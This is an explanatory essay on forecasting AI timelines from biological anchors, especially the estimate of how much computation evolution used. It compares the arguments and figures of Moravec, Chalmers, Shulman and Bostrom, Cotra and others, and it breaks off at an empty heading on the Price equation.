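# Biological anchors in AI timeline forecasting, and the objection that evolution is not a design process

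## What does it mean to forecast AI from evolution?

Biological anchors are estimates of how much computation it will take to train advanced AI, based on biological quantities such as the processing speed of a human brain, the length of a childhood or the size of the genome. The largest of these estimates comes from evolution. Animals have had nervous systems for roughly a billion years, and human intelligence evolved over that time. If forecasters could work out how much computation that process involved, and when engineers will be able to afford as much, they could estimate when advanced AI will arrive. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate of this computation, about 10^41 arithmetic operations.

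A common objection to forecasting AI from evolution is that evolution is not a design process. Critics argue that because evolution wasn't trying to build a mind, the resources it used are no guide to what engineers will need. Whether this objection succeeds depends on what the forecaster takes from evolution, and forecasters have taken quite different things.

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication on a computer chip. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures the number per second. Engineers train a modern AI system by running it on large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to improve its outputs. Training computation is the total FLOP this takes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that published a guide to Cotra's report in 2022, estimates that training PaLM,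 a Google language model from that year, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is roughly 17 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below Cotra's figure for evolution.

Natural selection is the change in a population that results when heritable differences affect how many offspring organisms leave. If hares with thicker fur raise more young in a cold valley, and the young tend to inherit that fur, thick fur spreads without anyone intending it. Fitness is the expected reproductive success of an organism or gene variant in a given environment. It is an expectation because chance also affects survival, as when lightning kills a well-furred hare, and it depends on the environment because the same fur is a handicap somewhere warm. Fitness also differs from intelligence, since a cleverer animal is less fit if it is expected to leave fewer offspring.

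### From octopuses to Chalmers

The argument from evolution to AI predates the numerical estimates based on it. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Hans Moravec (1976) noted that octopuses and squid evolved large brains and image-forming eyes independently of vertebrates, although molluscs and vertebrates both descend from an animal something like a hydra, with a primitive net of nerves. He described a filmed octopus that worked out how to pull the cork from a fishbowl to get at a lobster. Crows and ravens, whose last common ancestor with humans lived some 300 million years ago, manage difficult kinds of learning with brain regions that mammals do not have. Moravec reasoned that if intelligence evolved several times, it may be easier to build than people assume. He compared it to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built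 an aeroplane.

Moravec also used the flight analogy to explain what was holding AI back. He thought it lacked computing power, much as early aircraft had lacked engine power. Evolution made him confident that AI was possible, but he estimated the missing computing power from living brains rather than from evolutionary history. He compared the human visual system with a PDP-10, a standard research computer of the day, found a gap of a factor of about a million, and thought that electronics could close it within a decade.

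John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, was unconvinced by Moravec's argument. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) doubted that the ideas of the time would reach human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and suspected that existing computers could get there if somebody programmed them well enough. He also wrote that engineers need not build nerve nets just because animals have them, because "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution." This is probably the earliest version of the design objection to this particular argument, but McCarthy was denying only that engineers must follow evolution's route. He said in the same note that he shared Moravec's general optimism.

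Moravec later made the case at book length in *Mind Children* (1988). Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, read him as arguing that human engineering is already far better than evolution in some areas and will probably overtake it in the rest before long. On this reading, he concludes that engineers should be able to produce intelligence, since evolution did.

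The philosopher David Chalmers reduced this to an argument with two premises in *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010). The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. The second is that if evolution produced it, then we can produce AI before long. The conclusion is that, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long. "AI" here means artificial intelligence of at least human level, "before long" means within centuries, and a defeater is something like a nuclear war or a collective decision not to build AI. Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that evolution works "without requiring any antecedent intelligence or forethought", while people have both and should therefore be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster.

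Chalmers's argument relies on the fact that evolution is not a designer and has no foresight. If a far-sighted engineer had produced human brains, their existence would be much weaker evidence that human engineers can produce something comparable.

Chalmers also notes that one could resist the argument by holding that evolution needed superintelligent help, a non-mechanical process, a history too complicated for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. To isolate these objections, he adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the second premise more plausible, so the sceptic has to attack the first. He claims only a prima facie case. He thought the main bottleneck was finding the right algorithms, and he did not derive a date from hardware. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised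 if it arrived within three decades.

### Shulman and Bostrom's two arguments

The argument that we can create intelligence because evolution did doesn't specify how we would do it. Shulman and Bostrom noticed that the argument needs different assumptions depending on the method, and they split it into two versions.

The argument from problem difficulty treats evolution as evidence about the problem:

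1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

The conclusion is that engineers will soon produce human-level machine intelligence by a method of their choosing. "Non-hard" describes a world in which a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In the contrasting world, workable algorithms are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces such intelligence. Premise 2 is therefore a substantial claim, because the inhabitants of that one planet would also find that evolution had produced them.

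Premise 3 has a less obvious problem. Shulman and Bostrom point out that its confidence in engineers has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. If that confidence is strong enough, the argument is unnecessary, because someone who believes that programmers will solve even extremely difficult problems doesn't need to learn from evolution that this one is easier.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps premises 1 and 2 and adds a specific method, the genetic algorithm. This is a program that holds a population of candidate solutions, varies them, scores each with a "fitness function" and breeds from the high scorers. The new premise is that computers will soon be fast enough to recreate, on a human timescale, as much cumulative optimisation as natural selection exerted over our evolutionary past. The conclusion is that running such a program should produce results comparable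 to some of evolution's, including human-level intelligence.

This version relies much less, if at all, on the ingenuity of engineers, but it needs an estimate of how much computation it would take to rerun evolution. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a straightforward rerun would stay out of reach even after another century of Moore's law, the long-running trend of ever cheaper computing. Shortcuts would surely save a lot of computation, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the saving would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. They therefore fell back on the argument from problem difficulty, which has weaker support in some ways but does not require enough computation to rerun evolution.

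### Cotra's six anchors

Eight years later, Cotra (2020) used the number again for a different purpose in *Draft report on AI timelines*. She described the report as unfinished, with quantitative estimates "very much in flux". In it, she estimates when a developer might be able to afford the computation to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies would together affect the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

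The calculation has two parts. The first estimates how much computation the training would take with the algorithms and architectures of 2020. The second projects how much computation a developer will be able to buy in each later year.

To estimate the requirement, Cotra treats the human brain as a proof of concept and asks how much computation it took to "train" it. That question has no single obvious answer, so she uses six and gives each a weight. The table follows Epoch AI's account.

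| Anchor | What it supposes about training transformative AI | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | It takes about the computation one brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The model runs at about the brain's rate; feedback takes 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after about 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
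| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after about 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Genome | The model runs at about the brain's rate and has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | It takes about all the computation that nervous systems performed from the first neurons to modern humans | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra keeps back the last 10% for the possibility that all six anchors are much too low.

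The "horizon" is the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to an AI model made it better or worse. Cotra regards it as the largest source of uncertainty in her forecast. A model that answers true-or-false questions can be scored almost immediately, while one that learns to run a company might have to run for months before its performance can be judged. The longer this takes, the more computation the model needs to learn each lesson. Cotra measures the horizon in subjective seconds, where one subjective second is the time the model takes to process what a person processes in a second.

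The genome anchor in this table also supposes a training process like evolution, one that adjusts the genome and gets feedback only after years of life. Its compute estimate is eight orders of magnitude lower than the evolution anchor's, mainly because it assumes that modern training methods search far more efficiently than mutation and selection do.

The other half of the calculation turns a requirement into a date, and it rests on three trends. Algorithms improve, so that the same result takes half the computation every two to three years, up to a cap that differs between anchors. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years, until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Multiply what the money buys by the gain from better algorithms and the result is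 effective compute. In outline, the probability that transformative AI is affordable by year *y* is then

P(*y*) = Σ *w*ᵢ × P(*C*ᵢ ≤ *E*ᵢ(*y*))

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of anchor *i*, *C*ᵢ is the uncertain amount of computation it calls for, and *E*ᵢ(*y*) is the effective compute available to the largest project that year.

While all three trends hold, they together produce a tenfold gain about every two and a half years. An anchor that requires six more orders of magnitude is therefore reached about fifteen years later, and later still once the caps take effect. Cotra's median date from this exercise was around 2050.

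### Computing, optimising, designing

It is easy to say that evolution "computed" its way to the human brain, and easy to mean too much by it.

A process computes if one can describe its steps as operations on information. A program that prints the digits of π computes without improving anything. An optimiser reliably moves a system towards higher values of some quantity that one can specify. For example, gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, repeatedly shifts each parameter slightly in whichever direction reduces an error score. It does this without representing the finished network. In a design process, an agent represents a goal and uses foresight to choose the means to it. An aircraft engineer, for instance, can reject a wing on paper before anyone builds it.

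The 10^41 FLOP figure belongs to the plainest of these categories, since it estimates the computation done by animals' neurons. Natural selection has no processor of its own, and nobody has counted its operations. Shulman and Bostrom give the best explanation of why the neural activity of countless small animals should bear on how much computation it takes to find a human brain. In a genetic algorithm, scoring the candidates typically takes the most computation, and to score a candidate mind one would plausibly have to simulate its brain growing, learning and acting. On this view, the neurons' activity is the computation needed to test designs. It counts as the computation needed to find one only if selection does something useful with the test results. The figure is therefore useful to a forecaster only if selection is some sort of optimiser, but the calculation does not involve foresight.

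### Three uses of evolution

Moravec, Chalmers and Cotra all appeal to the same history, but they do not all ask it to prove the same thing.

The most modest use of evolution is as proof that intelligence can arise. This requires only that evolution be a physical process that produced human minds without a miracle. It need not be efficient, an optimiser, or likely to succeed again, because even a one-off fluke proves that intelligence is possible. To conclude that AI will arrive "before long", Chalmers must also assume that engineers can do at least as well as a process without forethought, and that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence.

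The computation done by evolution can also serve as an upper bound, an amount that would be enough although less might do. Holden Karnofsky defends Cotra's whole method in roughly this way in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. This use requires stronger assumptions. A search of that size must have a fair chance of working if someone runs it again, and engineers must be able to search at least as well as mutation and selection did. The count must also include everything that contributed to the result. Nuño Sempere (2022) objects to this last assumption in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, because evolution already had an environment, whereas an engineer would have to simulate one. Cotra does not treat 10^41 FLOP as an absolute ceiling, since she reserves 10% of her weight for larger requirements.

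The most demanding use of evolution is as a best estimate, on which training transformative AI will take about as much computation as evolution used. This is the evolution anchor taken alone, and the 10% weight Cotra gave it reflects Cotra's confidence in it. The best estimate requires everything the upper bound assumes, and also that human methods are not much better than natural selection. Together, these conditions amount to the equal-efficiency assumption that human architectures and training algorithms are about as efficient as natural selection at producing intelligence. Showing that nearly all of evolution's computation was wasted would refute the best estimate, but it would leave the upper bound intact and, if anything, make it more generous.

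## How much computation did evolution use?

Cotra got her estimate of 10^41 FLOP by multiplying three numbers. Others have multiplied different numbers and got estimates from about 10^37 to 10^60. Arithmetic errors explain some of that range, but most of it comes from disagreement about what to count. One author counts the activity of neurons, another also counts the environment the neurons responded to, and a third counts every atom.

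### Cotra's worms

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, the main text of her draft report, multiplies the time since the first neurons by the amount of neural computation going on at any one moment. ("TAI" is transformative AI.)

Cotra first estimates how long nervous systems have existed. Almost all animals have neurons, so the first nervous systems probably appeared around when animals split off from other organisms with complex cells, roughly 600 million years ago. She rounds this to 10^16 seconds, though it is about 1.9 × 10^16. The same passage also mentions a billion years, which would be 3.2 × 10^16 seconds, but a factor of two or three hardly matters here.

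For the rate, she needs a typical animal and a typical number of them. She picks nematodes, a phylum of tiny worms with somewhere between 10^20 and 10^22 members alive today. The laboratory worm *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. Cotra credits each worm with 10,000 FLOP/s, a little over one operation per synapse per second. The sum is then

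10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^25 FLOP/s

10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

At that rate the world's nematodes get through the computation that trained PaLM in about a quarter of a second.

Cotra uses nematodes to estimate how much computation it took to evolve human intelligence because small brains are so numerous. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s in total, slightly less than the nematodes. But there have been billions of people for only a small fraction of the period, whereas she thinks tiny animals have probably been about as common as they are now throughout it. So she takes the average ancestor to have been a very small animal in a very large population.

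Cotra describes the total both as the work of all animal brains and as the work of "our ancestors", but these are different quantities. Living nematodes are distant cousins of humans, and for hundreds of millions of years the human line has run through fish, early mammals and apes, whose populations were far smaller. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before agriculture at under 10^7. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, that many people perform 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the nematodes' rate. A count of the human line alone would be below 10^41, by an amount that depends on how long human ancestors stayed small and abundant. The wider count is still more sensible for estimating how much computation a rerun would take, since whoever ran it could not tell in advance which branch to keep.

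Cotra acknowledges two omissions that make 10^41 too low. The precursors of true neurons must have done something useful, and for an animal with very few neurons, simulating its DNA might take more computation than simulating its nervous system. She also thinks engineers could easily improve on evolution in some respects, which makes 10^41 too high as an estimate of what they will need. She assumes the two corrections cancel instead of working them out, and calls this "an easy fudge". She says she spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

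In the forecast, she uses a wide probability distribution around 10^41 to reflect her uncertainty about the length of the period, the number of ancestors and the computation in a nematode. She then multiplies it by a second distribution, which has a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and is skewed towards lower values because much less computation than evolution used might be enough.

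### Shulman and Bostrom's insects

Shulman and Bostrom had done a similar sum eight years earlier with different animals.

Shulman and Bostrom begin with the number of organisms, since each one is in some sense a trial. About 5 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and similar single-celled organisms) are alive today, compared with 10^19 insects and fewer than 10^10 people, so prokaryotes would dominate the count. Shulman and Bostrom then turn to counting neurons, because engineers with electricity don't need to reinvent the chemistry by which cells get their energy, and the insights that matter for AI may all lie in the structure of nervous systems.

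A honeybee has just under a million neurons, a fruit fly has 100,000, and most of the smaller insect species may have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom deliberately err on the high side by assuming that all 10^19 insects have as many neurons as a fruit fly, which makes 10^24 neurons. They multiply this by ten to account for birds, reptiles, mammals and copepods (small aquatic crustaceans), and reach 10^25.

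Next they estimate the computation needed to simulate one neuron, which depends on the model used. A very simple model takes 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million FLOP/s. A model that divides each neuron into many compartments takes three or four orders of magnitude more than Hodgkin–Huxley. A model that lumps neurons together into larger systems might take two or three orders of magnitude less than the simple one.

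Finally, they suppose that the whole billion years has to be simulated in a single year, so the computer must run a billion times faster than evolution did. This gives a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. Cotra's 10^41 is a total rather than a speed, so comparing the two requires multiplying the speed by the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10^7. The table shows this calculation using their inputs.

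| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed to finish in a year (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons lumped into systems | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 3 × 10^50 to 3 × 10^51 |

The arithmetic is right for the top of their range but not for the bottom. With 10^25 neurons, one operation per neuron per second and a billionfold speed-up, the bottom should be 10^34 FLOP/s, a thousand times more than the 10^31 they print. As a total, the printed figure is 3 × 10^38 FLOP and the corrected one is 3 × 10^41.

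The correction supports Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that a century of Moore's law would not provide enough computation. Japan's K computer, the world's most powerful when they were writing, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and they estimated that ordinary computers had recently gained an order of magnitude every 6.7 years. A century at that pace adds about fifteen orders of magnitude and reaches 10^31 FLOP/s, their printed minimum. By their printed figures, then, a century would be just about enough in the least demanding case. With the minimum corrected to 10^34 FLOP/s, it falls short by a factor of a thousand.

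The corrected minimum is also very close to Cotra's total, but this match means little because it depends on different assumptions about neurons. Shulman and Bostrom assume one operation per neuron per second, while Cotra assumes about thirty (*C. elegans* has 302 neurons and she gives it 10,000 FLOP/s). At Cotra's rate, Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons would perform 3 × 10^26 FLOP/s, or about 10^43 FLOP over a billion years. Replacing worms with insects therefore adds two orders of magnitude to Cotra's total, and some of that increase comes from the generous assumption about fruit flies.

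Both calculations also start at the first neurons, which is open to dispute. Shulman and Bostrom cite the computer scientist Eric Baum, who argues that some of the developments relevant to AI came earlier, in the way the genome itself is organised. Nobody has a good way to estimate how much computation those developments took. But if each of today's 5 × 10^30 prokaryotes did just one useful operation per second, they would contribute 5 × 10^46 FLOP over Cotra's 10^16 seconds, far more than all the worms in her calculation.

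### How many operations is a brain worth?

Neurons don't perform floating-point operations, so when Cotra says a brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, she means that a computer would need to do about that much arithmetic to match what the brain does. The amount depends on which parts of a neuron's behaviour matter, and neuroscientists have not settled this.

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023), a review written on a mentorship programme, Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt call this one of the most striking uncertainties in the whole method. They point to the range of estimates in Joe Carlsmith's study for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which runs from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, almost ten orders of magnitude. Cotra takes her brain figure from that study.

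Cotra uses the human brain in her evolution estimate only as a comparison with nematodes, so changing the figure for the brain doesn't directly change her total of 10^41 FLOP. But if a human brain needs a thousand times less arithmetic than she supposes because synapses are simpler, then a nematode's presumably does too. Scaling the nematode figure by Carlsmith's range gives totals from 10^38 to 7 × 10^47 FLOP. This is about as wide as the spread in Shulman and Bostrom's menu of neuron models, and for the same reason.

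There is some reason to prefer the models that need less computation. An engineer can test whether one simulated animal outperforms another using any model that reproduces their behaviour, even if it leaves out the membrane currents a biologist would need to understand how a neuron works. But that argument doesn't help anyone choose between one operation per neuron and a thousand, because nobody has shown how far the detail can be cut before the behaviour changes.

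Ahuja and Schmidt go further and doubt whether FLOP is a suitable unit for this. They compare using it to forecasting the first spaceship from trends in the size of ships, a comparison they take from the blogger Scott Alexander. Size is easy to measure, but building bigger ships does not bring spaceflight closer. They do not claim that AI progress is like this, but the comparison is a fair warning against assuming that a quantity is relevant because it can be measured.

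### Adding the environment

The estimates so far count only the computation done in brains, and Sempere objects that rerunning evolution would also require simulating an environment. He gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Running AlphaGo means keeping track of the board as well as running the network.

Jennifer Lin raises the same problem in her own review of Cotra's report and adds to it. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise her argument, a rerun needs three things that Cotra's sum leaves out:

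- a complex environment that resembles the Earth over the course of evolution;
- a space of possible brain designs as rich as the one that evolution explored;
- a way to connect the brains to the environment, which means simulating enough of each body for the animal to sense and act.

Lin doesn't think building such a world is beyond current technology. She thinks running it could take up a significant share of the total computation, but she doesn't say how much.

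Sempere offers two reference points, and Ahuja and Schmidt turn them into totals. A computer that meets the recommended specification for the video game Minecraft can perform about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. Running it for Cotra's 10^16 seconds takes

5 × 10^11 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 5 × 10^27 FLOP

which is nothing beside 10^41. The second reference point is a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere on a supercomputer with a peak speed of 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt run that machine for 10^16 seconds too and get 4 × 10^29 FLOP. They note that this is too high, and their own details show by how much. The machine simulated a full day of weather in 1,518 seconds, using about 4 × 10^16 FLOP. For 10^16 seconds of weather, or some 10^11 days, the cost is therefore nearer 5 × 10^27, the same as for Minecraft.

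On these figures the objection looks trivial, but they describe one game and one atmosphere, and Cotra's sum has 10^21 animals in it. If each animal needs a Minecraft-grade world of its own, the cost is

5 × 10^27 FLOP × 10^21 animals = 5 × 10^48 FLOP

and the environment now costs fifty million times as much as the brains. The entire difference comes from whether the animals share.

Neither extreme is realistic. A home computer running Minecraft handles a patch of ground and a few players, which is much less than a planet, but real animals share one world and don't each need a copy of it. A middle case divides the Earth's surface, about 5 × 10^14 square metres, into plots ten metres by ten and gives each plot its own computer capable of running Minecraft. These 5 × 10^12 computers together perform 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP/s. Over 10^16 seconds they use 2.5 × 10^40 FLOP, which adds only a quarter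 to Cotra's total.

Whether a quarter is enough depends on how much of its surroundings each animal notices. If 10^21 worms are spread evenly, each plot has 200 million, and its computer has about 2,500 FLOP/s to simulate each worm's surroundings. That may be plenty for an animal that mostly reacts to touch, warmth and a few chemicals. If it isn't, simulating the surroundings takes proportionally more computation, and ten thousand times more detail would put the total somewhere above 10^44.

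Shulman and Bostrom had already considered the objection in their 2012 paper, and thought a simpler artificial environment might be enough. AI programs that prove theorems or play simple games in tournaments often develop in very abstract environments. An environment designed to reward abstract reasoning could be better for evolving it than a copy of the Cambrian sea floor, where fast instincts and good eyesight are just as useful. They also suggested that a good test might measure an animal's competence in far fewer operations than its brain performs in a lifetime, in which case even the estimate based on counting neurons is too high.

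They concede that a sceptic could insist on a physically realistic simulation, and that evolution did not have to compute its realistic world. Complete microscopic accuracy would require an infeasible amount of computation, but they think it unlikely that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one that copies nature most closely. They also don't think using robots would avoid the problem. Robots could evolve in the real world without any simulation, but only in real time, so the important steps might take millions of years.

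Cotra assumes throughout her report that running a model takes much more computation than running its training environment, and she discusses this assumption in a later part. It is clearly right for a model that learns from text, code or images. She is less sure about a model that learns by acting in a rich simulated world, but she observes that programs that play video games use about as much computation as the games themselves. She also sees no reason why the computation needed for environments should grow faster than the computation needed for models. If the two need equal amounts, the total is only twice that of the model alone.

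These replies are good answers to the question of how little computation someone would need to evolve intelligence, but they are weaker as a defence of 10^41 as a measurement of the computation evolution used. Ahuja and Schmidt found this when they tried to extend Sempere's objection. They spent about fifteen hours trying to work out the least detailed world that could still produce intelligent life. They considered simulating only what human senses can detect, but this would leave out microbes, which affected human evolution even though no ancestor could see them. They also considered a smaller planet, which would have fewer habitats and mutations, and cutting out the long periods when not much happened, but they could not say which periods those were.

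They eventually gave up, partly because the exercise seemed to defeat its own purpose. The evolution anchor is appealing because it rests on something that actually happened. Once a forecaster replaces the Earth with a world that would take less computation to simulate and might still produce intelligence, the estimate rests on a guess about that world. The guess may well be right, but what happened on Earth is no longer evidence for it.

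Lin suggests another estimate, based on how many brain designs evolution could have reached and how much computation an algorithm would need to search through them. Trying every design in turn would give an upper bound, but nobody knows how to describe the space of designs. Brains have complicated loops of connections that run both forwards and backwards, and they rewire themselves during life. The bound from an exhaustive search would also not be useful. Baum very roughly estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived, and he argued that this was too few attempts for evolution to have searched the possible genomes by brute force.

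### Counting atoms

The blogger Meandering Moose presents the most extreme form of the environment objection in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). The argument is about why neurons should be special.

The blogger says neural activity is special when a child learns because it changes the brain and gradually makes it more capable, which a heartbeat does not do. In evolution, DNA is what changes. What an animal learns during its life does not alter the genes it passes on, and its neurons matter only because they affect how many offspring it leaves. The same is true of its heart, its gut and the weather. On this view, a count of evolution's computation has to include all of them, down to the molecules.

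The estimate takes 10^28 atoms per person and 10^10 people, then multiplies by a million to allow for other life and the environment. Each atom gets one operation per second for 10^16 seconds:

10^28 × 10^10 × 10^6 × 10^16 = 10^60 FLOP

The post gives 10^40 atoms and 10^70 operations, but the factors it lists multiply to 10^44 atoms and 10^60 operations. Ahuja and Schmidt make the same correction to the total. They also find the factor of a million arbitrary, and they point out that one operation per atom is far too low, since every atom interacts with the others and the number of operations needed grows faster than the number of atoms. The blogger admits that one operation per atom is too low, but doesn't expect AI developers ever to reach this limit, because they can learn from working brains.

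The argument about DNA is correct in that neurons have no special place in the process of selection itself. Shulman and Bostrom single them out because an engineer would have to simulate them to find out how well a candidate mind performs. But the engineer can usually replace the gut with a number that goes down when the animal doesn't eat.

Counting atoms also gives matter the same weight whatever its role in evolution. A granite boulder three times as heavy as a person contains roughly as many atoms as the person does, so by this method it contributes about as much computation to the evolution of intelligence. The 10^60 figure estimates the computation needed for a crude simulation of a large amount of matter. It is reasonable only for someone who believes that intelligence will evolve only in a physically faithful copy of the Earth.

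### Counting sunlight

Another way to avoid deciding which parts of nature compute is to ask how much computation the planet could have afforded. The AI forecaster Ege Erdil does this in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. He treats the Earth as a computer with a power supply and uses the Landauer limit, the minimum energy that it takes to erase one bit of information:

E = *k* × *T* × ln 2

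Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. Ordinary computers constantly erase information, for example by overwriting old results, so a fixed supply of energy limits how much they can compute.

The Earth takes in about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^-23 joules, so the energy would cover about 10^47 erasures a year. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, who describe the calculation step by step, Erdil then makes four reductions:

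| Reason for the reduction | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, so each erasure costs a hundred times more | 2 |
| Each FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures | 2 to 3 |
| Real physical systems need far more energy than the Landauer limit | 4 to 5 |
| Most of the Earth's energy does not go into evolution | 2 to 3 |

This leaves about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The reductions add up to between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude, so the total could be anywhere from 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP.

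Only the energy supply, the formula and the temperature come from physics, and on their own they allow 10^54 erasures over a billion years. The other three reductions are judgements, and the result depends mostly on them. The last is especially hard to assess, because it isn't clear what it would mean for a joule of sunlight to go "into evolution". Still, the energy supply is a useful check on Cotra's estimate, because it is known much more precisely than the number of worms in the Precambrian. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so at 10^15 FLOP/s it performs 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. If worms are about as efficient, there was far more than enough energy for Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, which would need 2 × 10^27 joules, less than a millionth of the energy that reached the Earth in a billion years.

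Ahuja and Schmidt try to lower Erdil's upper bound by assuming less computation per joule. They replace the Landauer limit with the energy efficiency of a human brain, or of a whole human body. They reason that the average joule of sunlight produces less computation than a joule of human food, since much sunlight is reflected into space or warms the air. Treating all sunlight as if it powered brains or bodies should therefore still overestimate the computation evolution used.

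| Exchange rate | Lower bound (FLOP) | Best guess (FLOP) | Upper bound (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit | 6.19 × 10^35 | 6.19 × 10^41 | 6.19 × 10^46 |
| Whole body (food energy) | 1.79 × 10^35 | 1.79 × 10^37 | 1.67 × 10^40 |
| Brain energy | 1.73 × 10^36 | 8.67 × 10^37 | 6.07 × 10^40 |

They conclude that the ceiling on evolution's computation falls to about 2 × 10^40 FLOP, a little below Cotra's estimate.

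This conclusion appears to rest on a mistake. At 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, one year of the Earth's energy supply would power 2 × 10^38 FLOP. Counting the energy use of a whole body, about 100 watts, the figure is 4 × 10^37. Both are within a factor of about two of Ahuja and Schmidt's best guesses, so the last two rows seem to cover one year of sunlight, whereas the text describes the energy absorbed over the last billion years. Multiplying by the missing billion gives best guesses of about 2 × 10^46 and 9 × 10^46 FLOP, with upper bounds above 10^49. The new ceiling would then be well above Cotra's figure, as one would expect from a calculation that assumes all sunlight powers brains. Ahuja and Schmidt published the work as a draft and warned that they might not have checked every fact.

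Their warning about the whole approach is stronger. The energy a process uses does not limit how much computation it takes to simulate it. A protein molecule folds using hardly any energy, and a computer that simulates the fold atom by atom uses vastly more. Shulman and Bostrom's figures show the same gap. In their most detailed model, simulating the world's neurons for a billion years takes 3 × 10^51 FLOP, over a million times Erdil's estimate of the most the entire planet could have performed. The two figures are compatible because Erdil estimates how much computation nature did, while Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much it would take to imitate nature in a given amount of detail.

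Erdil's figure of 10^45 is therefore a fairly generous allowance for the neural activity that Cotra counts, with room for other processing in living things. It doesn't resolve Sempere's question of how much computation a person would need to simulate the environment around the neurons.

### The estimates compared

The totals below are for one Earth and don't correct for the possibility that evolution was lucky. They also exclude the information that selection stored in the genome, which is separate from the computation that went on in animals. Calculations that need a length of time use each author's own figure.

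| Estimate | What evolution's computation is taken to be | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | The activity of 10^21 nematode-sized nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, as printed | A simulation of 10^25 neurons for a billion years | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end corrected | The same | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 |
| Cotra plus one shared Minecraft-grade world | Neural activity and a single simple environment | 10^41 |
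| Cotra plus a Minecraft-grade computer for every 100 square metres | Neural activity and an Earth-sized simple environment | 1.25 × 10^41 |
| Cotra plus a Minecraft-grade world per animal | Neural activity and a private environment for each animal | 5 × 10^48 |
| Erdil | The operations that the Earth's energy supply could support, after reductions | 10^45 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, Landauer limit | The same, with their own reductions | 6 × 10^41 |
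| Ahuja and Schmidt, whole body | The Earth's energy used as efficiently as a human body uses food (apparently for one year only) | 2 × 10^37 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, brain energy | The Earth's energy used as efficiently as a human brain (apparently for one year only) | 9 × 10^37 |
| Meandering Moose, corrected | One operation per second for every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10^60 |

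## Does natural selection optimise anything?

Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP is useful to a forecaster only if natural selection optimises something, and the obvious candidate is fitness. Birch (2016) reports in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that ecologists often take for granted that selection maximises fitness, while most population geneticists, who study how gene frequencies change, doubt that anyone can justify the assumption.

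### The Price equation

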